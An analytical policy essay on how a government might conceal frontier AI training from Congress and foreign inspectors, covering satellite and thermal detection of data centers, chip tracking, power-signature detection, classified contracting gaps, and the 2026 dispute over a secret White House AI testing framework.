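Satellite images are most useful while a site is under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), by an analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, compares a company's announcements with such images. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, said in October 2024 that it had started building a 100 MW site in Ajman, and an image from the day before confirmed it. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed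 to be only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to finish within 15 months, though most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and it later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

The earliest image of the Ajman site, from May 2024, shows two fenced yards and some storage units near a power station. Nobody could have told from it what Khazna was planning. The analyst concluded that satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings may look ordinary to anyone who doesn't already know where to look.

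Satellite images also show little of what happens inside. Before the roof goes on, a building's foundations may reveal how many rows of computers it will hold, but afterward an observer sees cooling equipment and parked cars. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips. Another analyst accepted that nobody can see the chips, but thought rough estimates of capacity were still worthwhile. For xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, Epoch AI's method gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW; the published figure was 300 MW. Even that rough estimate would show a legislator that the site was too big for an agency's routine office computing.

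### Power lines, water and heat

Transmission lines can also reveal a large data center. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, points out that even public satellite images show the lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as big AI sites. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data center now gets its electricity through buried lines.

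A site that generates its own power can do without a big new transmission line, but it needs turbines, exhaust stacks and usually a gas pipeline. Water use is a less reliable clue because cooling towers evaporate a lot of water, while air-cooled chillers rely mainly on fans and refrigerant. Colossus uses both cooling systems.

Heat is harder to disguise, and in Memphis it exposed a false statement. xAI had installed 35 gas turbines to power Colossus, and local officials, including the mayor, said that only 15 were running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), an environmental group, released thermal images of the site and reported that nearly all the turbines were running. The Guardian counted 33 giving off heat, as Willison (2025) noted on his technology blog.

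The Law Center said xAI had no permits, while the Federation of American Scientists reported that the company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines. Willison quotes a webinar speaker who argued that temporary turbines could stay for up to 364 days without an air permit. In July 2025 xAI got approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

In the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse used the Memphis images in 2026 to argue that the Environmental Protection Agency had to act on xAI's turbines across the border in Mississippi. By then, Floodlight's reporters had used the same technique there, and its *'A different set of rules'* describes the thermal footage they shot from a drone over the turbines.

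An environmental group used an aircraft and a thermal camera to correct a city government about equipment inside the city. But the group already knew the data center's address, so it did not use heat to discover a site unknown to the public. Finding unknown data centers this way may become easier, because SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters.

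### How small a hidden site would have to be

Researchers who study possible AI treaties have asked whether a country could hide a large data center from foreign inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises inspectors to track chips rather than rely on spotting secret buildings. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so their output is easier to follow. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites, which would make each building less conspicuous.

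Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 interviews with experts. They treat satellite images, inspections of suspect buildings and analysis of power use as supplements, because a determined government could get around each of them. They put more trust in monitoring devices on or near the chips, and in whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. They add that avoiding one method may expose the project to another. For example, a government that put its computers under the sea to avoid satellites would probably have to hire one of the few companies with experience of this, and its employees could talk. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the sea an unlikely hiding place and think a concealed site on land is more plausible.

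How easily outsiders can find a site depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites of four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 200 MW | A large cooling plant, a substation and power lines | High, and deliberate concealment is difficult |
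| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers far too big for a building of 2,000 square meters | High, unless someone deliberately hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

A data center stops looking unusual as its power draw falls to around 10 MW. Only 3% of smaller American commercial buildings have cooling towers, so a big set of them beside a small building is odd. An ordinary chiller would attract little attention, and a steady 1 MW load would hardly stand out in a utility's records. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW.

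The 10 MW figure comes from one test, in which a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above that size in a set of satellite images and missed four smaller ones. The test shows that a computer can recognize a data center in a picture, but searching a whole country also requires sorting through millions of pictures without too many false alarms. The result is therefore consistent with the Federation of American Scientists' warning about searching from scratch. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, and that if a government actively conceals its sites, nobody can rule out hidden ones of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

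With current chips, 10 MW running for 100 days could do roughly four times the computation that went into GPT-4. That is far short of the frontier but enough to keep adapting a finished model to secret data. The training run an agency could most easily afford would use a hundred megawatts, which puts it in the table's top row, where a dedicated building is difficult to hide.

Chip sales also limit how large a hidden site could be. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace much of the rest too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That sets a rough ceiling on the largest hidden site, but a high one, because a million chips could fill one of the biggest data centers in the world. Smuggling shows how easily chips go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates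 that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing in China.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, describes a similar case. It recommends, rather than forecasts, an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. The project estimated that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million.

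The estimate depends on the word "unambiguous", since American officials might suspect much well before they could prove it. It also covers only chip diversion. The project's members think the United States would very likely find a site of about 500,000 H100-equivalents once it was running, though they are less sure of that.

### When a state hides from its own legislators

All these researchers imagine one government looking for another's data centers. The watching government has its own satellites and spies, and perhaps a treaty that lets its inspectors in. Members of Congress depend for most of these resources on the executive branch, which would be hiding the program. The National Reconnaissance Office would take the sharpest pictures of a secret site in Nevada, and its director works for the president. The draft treaty assumes that "domestic authorities" can consult chip purchase records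 and use more precise tools than satellites, but in the United States those authorities are mostly federal agencies.

A government can also use its control of its territory to limit some of what outsiders can see. Koopmanschap and Barten note that outsiders can observe a site by satellite without anyone's permission, but they need access to the airspace to fly over it and the utility's cooperation to check its electricity records. A federal agency could have the airspace over its site closed and ask its utility to keep the account confidential. If it built on federal land, it would generally not need county zoning approval or a building permit, so Epoch AI would find little in the local files it searches. Gas turbines on the site would make it less dependent on a utility. Federal facilities ordinarily still need air permits, often from a state agency, but officials could ask that agency to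 keep sensitive details confidential. Emergency powers might remove some of the remaining permit requirements.

Satellite images are harder to suppress. American satellite companies' licenses let the government restrict what they collect or sell for national security reasons, but these rules don't bind Airbus, which is European, or the European Space Agency, whose free images are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Suppliers would also know something about the program, and Harris and Harris point out that American data centers rely on Chinese factories for key components.

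Legislators can also do things that a foreign inspector can't, such as summon the official who signed the lease, question the secretary of energy in public, or visit the town and talk to the people who poured the concrete. Engel learned about Oak Ridge in much this way during the Second World War. A member who knows of a fenced site with a gigawatt of cooling equipment has enough to start asking questions, even if every permit is secret.

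It is easier to announce the building and classify the work, as the Energy Department already does. Its Los Alamos laboratory has publicly announced a supercomputer called Mission. The laboratory plans to open it in 2027 and use it for classified simulations of nuclear weapons, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University.

### Local secrecy around private sites

A company could conceal a project from some local officials even without classification. When xAI came to Memphis in 2024, the mayor, the chamber of commerce and the utilities knew beforehand, but several members of the City Council learned of it the night before the announcement or on the day, according to NPR (2024). One of them was Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, who represents the district where the site is. At the press conference, a reporter asked for the location, and a speaker declined to give it "due to global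 security concerns". According to ProPublica, the council had no say because xAI did not ask for tax breaks, so its plans did not need review by elected officials.

Developers also commonly ask county officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before naming the company behind a project. There seems to be no reliable national count of these agreements. They usually protect a company's land prices and its plans from competitors, but they would work just as well for a company building for an intelligence agency. County officials might keep the secret without knowing that it was the government's, as Fairfax County did when Rockwell built the National Reconnaissance Office's headquarters.

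The Memphis location was secret only briefly, and within a year an environmental group was photographing the turbines. This kind of secrecy helps most while a company is buying land and signing power contracts, before local people can object.

### A visible site with a hidden purpose

A large site is hard to hide, but Epoch AI often can't tell who uses it or how much of it each customer has, because cloud companies keep those agreements secret. An agency that rented one hall on a large campus would not add to the cooling equipment that outsiders count.

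Someone who could measure a site's electricity use closely might also be able to tell whether it is training a model. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls in step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting this rhythm. When the operator made no effort to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms for 1% of sites that were only running finished models for users. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, far more often than utilities normally record a customer's use.

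Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data rather than measurements from a real data center. They stress that a meter detects a regular rhythm, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off. The meter also could not identify the model being trained, since a weather model and a code-breaking model could produce much the same trace. A committee would need the agency's permission to install a meter, and would still have to ask what the computers were working on.

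## Secret work inside companies that already build AI

A company that runs AI data centers already has an ordinary commercial reason for its buildings, power contracts and engineers. In the early 1970s, the CIA had to invent such a reason to raise a Soviet submarine that had sunk about three miles deep in the Pacific in 1968, because the ship it needed was too strange to escape notice. The billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name to the project, and his company said that the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* would mine metal-rich lumps from the seabed. The ship lifted part of the submarine in the summer of 1974, and the cover story held until newspapers exposed it in early 1975. When a journalist then asked the CIA for related records, the agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any, which lawyers still call a "Glomar response".

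Hughes had no seabed mining business, so the CIA had to invent one as cover, much as the National Reconnaissance Office used Rockwell's name to hide its headquarters. AI companies already train models, so an agency could pay one to train another model without needing a cover story.

### Clearing a company

Before a company can do secret work, it needs a *facility clearance*, an official finding that the firm as a whole may receive classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it. The firm must be American, and foreign owners must not have too much influence over it. The holders of at least three posts must also have personal clearances: a senior manager, a security officer and an official who watches for insider threats.

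The Code of Federal Regulations requires the senior manager to "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations". Other executives may know much less. Security officials can let a company exclude some of them from classified information, and the board can certify that the company has formally excluded an executive who is waiting for a clearance. Officials also assess a parent company and its subsidiary separately, so an AI company could put its secret work in a small subsidiary, and most of the parent's leaders would know only that the subsidiary had government customers.

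The company is not allowed to advertise its clearance, but it can advertise jobs that require one, so job postings can be a clue that it is cleared. Officials can also grant a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract and confirm it only to the agency that asked for it. A committee could ask for the government's records of clearances, but it would need a reason to ask about a particular firm.

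Cleared staff usually work on separate computers. The big cloud companies run *isolated regions*, groups of data centers with no connection to the internet. Amazon opened one for top-secret work in 2014 under a $600 million contract with the CIA. In 2024 Microsoft put a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a top-secret cloud, where the model could answer questions and read analysts' files but could not learn from them.

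Training takes far more computing. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity for government customers, spread over its Top Secret, Secret and less restricted regions. These plans are public, but Amazon pays for the construction and recovers the cost through its service charges, so the committees never see a building project.

### Gaps in the contract records

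The Federal Procurement Data System is a public database of government contracts, meant to inform both Congress and the public. Under *Subpart 4.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules, agencies leave out any contract whose entry would contain classified information or endanger national security. They can also enter an unclassified contract under a generic code if naming the contractor could put the mission or the company at risk, but the contracting officer must explain the decision in the file. The database excludes leases of real property too, so an agency that rented an empty hall and installed its own computers would not have to report the lease.

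The CIA does not have to report classified awards, and it told government auditors that it did not have to report unclassified ones either, according to Federal News Network's *Massive inconsistencies continue to affect data* (2014).

The database also excludes *other transaction agreements*, which let the Pentagon negotiate its own terms for research and prototypes instead of using the standard ones. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon does not track critical information about them. Pentagon officials told the auditors that the agreements are flexible but can bring less oversight of a contractor's costs. GAO has separately found that agencies do not consistently report them on USAspending, the government's public spending website. AI companies already use these agreements,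 including OpenAI, whose agreement for frontier AI prototypes, worth up to $200 million, the Pentagon announced in June 2025.

Under the law as it stood in 2025, the Pentagon had to notify the defense committees in writing 30 days before making a prototype agreement that it expected to cost more than $500 million.

Subcontracts put one more company between the agency and the people who do the work. The procurement database doesn't cover subcontracts, and GAO has found the subcontract figures on USAspending incomplete and inaccurate. The main contractor must hold a clearance at least as high as its subcontractor's, even if only the subcontractor has access to classified information.

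| Method | What the public can find | What a committee would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Work in an isolated cloud region | The company's announcement of the region | A charge for cloud services |
| Classified contract | Nothing | An amount within a classified program or a services line |
| Other transaction agreement | Sometimes an announcement and a maximum price | A research project, with notice in advance if it is very large |
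| Subcontract | At most, the main contractor's name | The main contract |

A committee with cleared staff can ask for the documents behind any of these entries, but the staff have no particular reason to ask about an ordinary charge for cloud services.

### The Pentagon's classified AI in 2026

The Pentagon grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they hold. Impact Level 5 is for sensitive unclassified data and Level 6 is for secret data. Level 7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

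On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its Level 6 and 7 networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup. The agreements cover "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Some companies had contracts and others were still settling details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would arrive or how much, if anything, it would pay.

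Anthropic was missing from the list, although its models had been the first on the classified networks, through a partnership with the software contractor Palantir. The company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, while the Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain and formally notified lawmakers, according to correspondence reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

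Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to suppliers other than Anthropic by September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said soldiers using Maven, the military's main AI system for intelligence and command, preferred the newer OpenAI models and found xAI's Grok much faster.

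In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two legal designations against Anthropic as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

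Despite the ban, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos, a frontier model that Anthropic had not yet released to the public, when Breaking Defense wrote about the agreements in May. If so, one part of the Pentagon had access to the model while the Pentagon was publicly trying to get rid of its supplier. Legislators who relied on the Pentagon's announcements would have had the wrong impression.

The intelligence agencies buy cloud services through their own contracts. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for a contract called C2E, which serves all the agencies and could be worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. The individual orders that agencies place under it are generally not public.

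Outsiders also now have a harder time finding out who runs the Pentagon's AI. After President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned its website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the site now names only two officials and that spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. A former Pentagon official told her that who runs such a program "isn't a minor detail". A committee can still get the name by asking, but its staff have lost an easy way to notice when someone leaves.

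### Memorandum 11

The policy behind these arrangements is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, revoked some of that administration's restrictions.

Memorandum 11 gave officials 90 days to write a plan for the computing that national security agencies need. The plan "should include" new AI computing facilities with high security and a test range, if Congress provides the money. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as "driving the buildout" of such facilities, but the memorandum provides no money, so a government-built site would still need the committees' approval.

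The agencies also had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. They should normally adapt commercial or open-source models. They may customize a model or develop one themselves if security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

This general permission could make it easier to start a secret training program without reporting it. Agencies should report significant work that the president specifically orders, but a director who relied on Memorandum 11 could argue that the president had only set a policy, not ordered this particular project.

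Another provision requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which personnel depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency could do this most simply by keeping its own copy of the model on machines it controls. The supplier could not then turn off the model if it objected to a use, and if the machines were on an isolated network, it might never learn of the use.

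There is a serious military argument for this clause. The appeals court majority in the Anthropic case worried that a model might shut down during an operation and cause the operation to fail. But the clause also takes away a supplier's power to stop secret work it considers wrong, and the supplier may be the only outside party that understands the model.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. An agency head can make exceptions of up to a year, for reasons such as testing or urgent operations, but must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The public text never mentions Congress. It required a classified annex by early September, and a separate policy on AI in national security systems that would include reporting requirements, but it does not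 specify who would receive the reports.

### A classified training run on rented computers

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to train a company's finished model further on intercepted communications. It needs 100 megawatts of servers for 100 days, which would cost $0.6 to $1.2 billion to rent.

The agency already has a classified cloud contract, so it does not need a new one. Its contracting officer signs a *task order*, a purchase under that contract, and a cleared manager signs for the cloud company. The cloud company then subcontracts with the AI company for a copy of the model and a team of cleared engineers. The agency's payment records list only the cloud company, and the AI company's accounts show income from a large cloud provider, which is normal for an AI company.

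The agency pays monthly bills of roughly $180 to $360 million. If the run starts in mid-August, the agency can charge about half of it to each of two budget years, because the government's budget year ends on September 30. If the run costs $900 million and the agency usually spends $1.5 billion a year on cloud services, its spending in each of those years is about 30% higher than usual. The agency can truthfully tell the committees that its analysts are using more AI.

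| Who | What they sign or see | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Agency program manager | The request for the work | The purpose, the data and the results |
| Agency budget office | The bills and the budget book | The amount, and probably the purpose |
| Cloud company's cleared manager | The task order | The size and security level, and perhaps the purpose |
| Cloud company's finance staff | Income from a government customer | The amount |
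| AI company's cleared engineers | Nondisclosure agreements and the training results | What the model can do |
| Committee staff | The budget book | That cloud spending rose by 30% |

Renting also avoids a budget rule that applies to some long leases. When a lease covers more than three-quarters of an asset's useful life, or most of its value, the government generally has to treat it as a purchase and set aside the full cost at the start. A 100-day run on machines that last about four years is far below that limit.

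The agency would still have to notify the intelligence committees of an activity this significant. If it did, the members would know about the run even though the budget book described it vaguely.

A secretly built model might also spread between agencies, because Memorandum 11 orders them to set up exchanges for sharing data and models across classified networks. A model that several agencies use is much harder to hide from Congress than one that stays in a single data hall.

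### When the company pays

A company could also train the model on its own computers and at its own expense, which would be the cheapest way for the government to get secret access to a company model. Officials might suggest which skills to emphasize, watch the tests and use the finished model in a locked room at the company's office.

A federal law from the 1880s forbids officials to accept "voluntary services", except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress wanted to stop people from doing unauthorized work and then demanding payment. The Justice Department and GAO have long read the ban narrowly, allowing a supplier to work for free if it agrees in writing beforehand never to ask for payment.

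Other rules keep agencies from adding outside money to what Congress gives them. An official who receives cash for the government must normally pass it to the Treasury, and an agency needs a statute before it can keep gifts of money or property. Some agencies have one, including the Energy Department, which may accept property that helps its work. That property could include computers.

Federal laboratories can use an easier route, a *cooperative research and development agreement*. The laboratory contributes staff, equipment and know-how but no money, and the company may contribute all of these and money. The laboratory can withhold the results for up to five years from people who file Freedom of Information requests. A nuclear weapons laboratory could sign such an agreement with an AI company without asking Congress for money.

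In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1, a price unrelated to the cost of providing them. They did this openly, to win customers, but a secret arrangement could be priced the same way.

The government could not lawfully promise to pay the company later, because officials may not commit money that Congress has not yet provided. But it could use other incentives that need no new appropriation. Memorandum 11 offers willing companies shared intelligence about threats, help with vetting staff and better protection for their data centers. Officials could also delay a model's release or allow it.

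Taxpayers might still pay for some of the company's spending. A contractor can charge part of its own research as overhead on contracts that reimburse its costs, as long as no contract required that research. The committees would see slightly higher prices for unrelated work.

Appropriators would therefore learn very little, because they work from requests for money and the agency would need to request almost none. The agency would still have to tell the intelligence committees if it used the model for important work, but if it failed to tell them, nothing in the budget would prompt a member to ask.

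### Who outside the government might object

Rival suppliers have exposed secret contracts before. In 2021 the NSA awarded Amazon a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion under the code name WildandStormy. The public heard about it because Microsoft challenged the award at GAO, which upheld part of the complaint. The NSA reevaluated the bids and chose Amazon again in 2022. Rivals can expose a contract this way when they know they have lost business. But GAO generally does not hear challenges to the award of other transaction agreements, and a rival has nothing to challenge when a company gives its model away.

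The Pentagon has eight suppliers on its classified networks, so more companies might complain of favoritism to their senators, but each company is also easier to replace. Anthropic's refusal brought a dispute over surveillance and weapons into open court, where any legislator could follow it. Anthropic says that being blacklisted has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other companies will weigh that loss before refusing a secret request.

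Investors are a weaker check. A training run that costs $250 million in equipment and power would be a small expense for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on data centers, and directors without clearances could not ask what it was for. Securities law requires listed companies to disclose important events to investors, but they can usually describe secret work in general terms as government business.

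Auditors can read the accounts in more detail, although outside auditors need clearances to see the classified contracts. A company normally has to keep accurate books, but the head of a national security agency can release it from that duty by written order, under authority from the president. The agency must send the intelligence committees a summary of such orders every October, so an attempt to hide the work from a company's accountants could alert Congress to it. Agencies can avoid this by recording the spending accurately under a dull name, such as research.

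In 2018, after thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Maven, then a project to analyze drone footage, Google decided not to renew the contract. The employees could organize because the work was unclassified. On the rented run, the engineers who know the purpose would face prosecution for revealing it. A company that trains the model at its own expense would probably use many employees without clearances, bound only by the company's confidentiality agreements. They might not know that the government had asked for the model, but they would know what it could do, and a senator's office could ask them.

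## What Congress has been told about classified AI testing

In 2026 the executive branch set up and announced a program to test frontier models, then declined to describe its rules. Senators, reporters and lawyers have tried to learn them. The program tests models that companies have built, and nothing published about it is evidence that the government is secretly building its own model.

### An open order with a classified core

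President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, which would include finding and exploiting software flaws. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

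By the same deadline, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for AI companies. A company can ask whether a model it is developing crosses the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order uses the word "classified" for the tests but not for the framework. It also says that it does not authorize any mandatory license or preclearance for AI models.

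Trump's order does not require agencies to report to Congress. Five weeks after he signed it, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) told members that the order did not define a covered frontier model and relied on money Congress had already appropriated. The Treasury, for example, had made no specific fiscal 2027 request for a new clearinghouse for information about software flaws, so the budget would not have alerted a committee to it. The paper also warned that the testing could miss dangerous models if major companies declined to take part or if the criteria were too narrow. Members could not judge whether the criteria were too narrow without seeing them.

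### The companies saw the rules first

In June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Legislators' aides could read those reports without a clearance. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the change (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), so the complaints did not come only from Democrats.

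The White House met its August 1 deadline for the AI framework. Three days later, people familiar with the discussions said the White House would give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent in edits, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico.

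Meanwhile, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) were still asking what the rules were. In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent to six senior officials on August 3, they complained about the administration's conduct in June. On June 12 the Commerce Department had used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours. The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days before the department lifted the order.

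The senators wrote that the executive branch must keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers that Congress delegated to it. They asked which agencies and officials decide whether a model is too risky, what part the NSA plays, which laws allow the restrictions and how a company can appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary".

Warner is vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee and therefore a member of the Gang of Eight (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). His signature on the letter suggests that on August 3 even one of the best-informed members of Congress lacked basic facts about the testing. But members sometimes ask in public for information they have already received in secret, because they can discuss a public answer. The senators also had little means to force a reply, because they belonged to the minority party and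 the majority controls the committees that issue subpoenas. In October two Democratic senators were still asking the administration about industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

### What the lawsuit produced

The Protect Democracy Project filed its Freedom of Information Act request on August 7 and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group argued the White House had set up a regulatory process without any legislation or legal authority. California state senator Josh Becker provided one of the supporting declarations.

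Within two weeks, the White House science office handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework and the documents naming the trusted partners. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. It did have to list what it was withholding. The list, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes it, contains:

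- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the framework
- 28 messages to AI labs naming the partners that could have early access to a model, dated from June 25 to September 17

Officials sent the first of these messages five weeks before they finished the framework, which supports the senators' complaint that the administration was making decisions case by case, without settled rules.

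The government relied mainly on the exemption for national security secrets, which covers only information that officials have properly classified. The order had not required anyone to classify the framework, so officials must have separately decided to classify at least part of it. No court appears to have ruled on the claim.

The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions apply to requests from the public, and the act states that it does not authorize withholding information from Congress. The administration therefore could not use the exemptions that stopped Protect Democracy to refuse a committee that demanded the seven pages. It could raise other objections, such as the confidentiality of advice to the president, and the committee would then have to negotiate or go to court.

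### Reasons for the secrecy

The government told Protect Democracy that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage" to national security. It also said that the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that the labs had submitted. A list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest foreign spies, so it is reasonable to keep the names secret.

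The case for classifying the tests is also strong. Anyone who knew the exact tests and the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. The Congressional Research Service also raised the concern that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target.

These reasons apply less well to the framework, because the companies already have it. If the Harrises are right that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American lab, China could get the text from a lab before most members of Congress have read it.

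Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, they argued that secrecy would erode public trust and put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. Rules that only the largest companies can read might also serve those companies. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that the secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

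The five senators argued that customers may choose a Chinese model if they can't predict when Washington will cut off an American one. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order, but they did not show that the order caused the rise.

Critics and the White House also disagree about whether the framework is voluntary. Allen wrote that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, while the order rules out mandatory preclearance. Both could be accurate, because a company that is free to decline the tests might still take part for fear of a shutdown like the one the Commerce Department imposed on two of Anthropic's models in a day. Legislators can't settle this without the framework's text and some account of what officials have told the companies privately.

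### Who in Congress was briefed

The clearest public record is of briefings held in late April, before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A committee aide said the companies discussed their latest models, the models' implications for critical infrastructure security, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on what its models can do.

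The companies, not the government, gave these briefings. They could describe a model's abilities to a committee, but not a threshold that the NSA had yet to set. They also chose what to present, and no law requires them to brief the committee again when a later model does something alarming.

The public does not know which committees the government has briefed on the classified tests. The intelligence committees normally hear about NSA work in closed session, so the lack of news reports is weak evidence that no briefing took place. Senator Rockefeller's 2003 briefing on the NSA's surveillance program, for example, went unreported for more than two years.

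### The encryption findings

The testing program deals with models that companies plan to release. The most serious discovery of 2026 came from research on models they had not released, and officials learned of it in private conversations that began in the summer. VandeHei reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, though they had not yet broken encryption.

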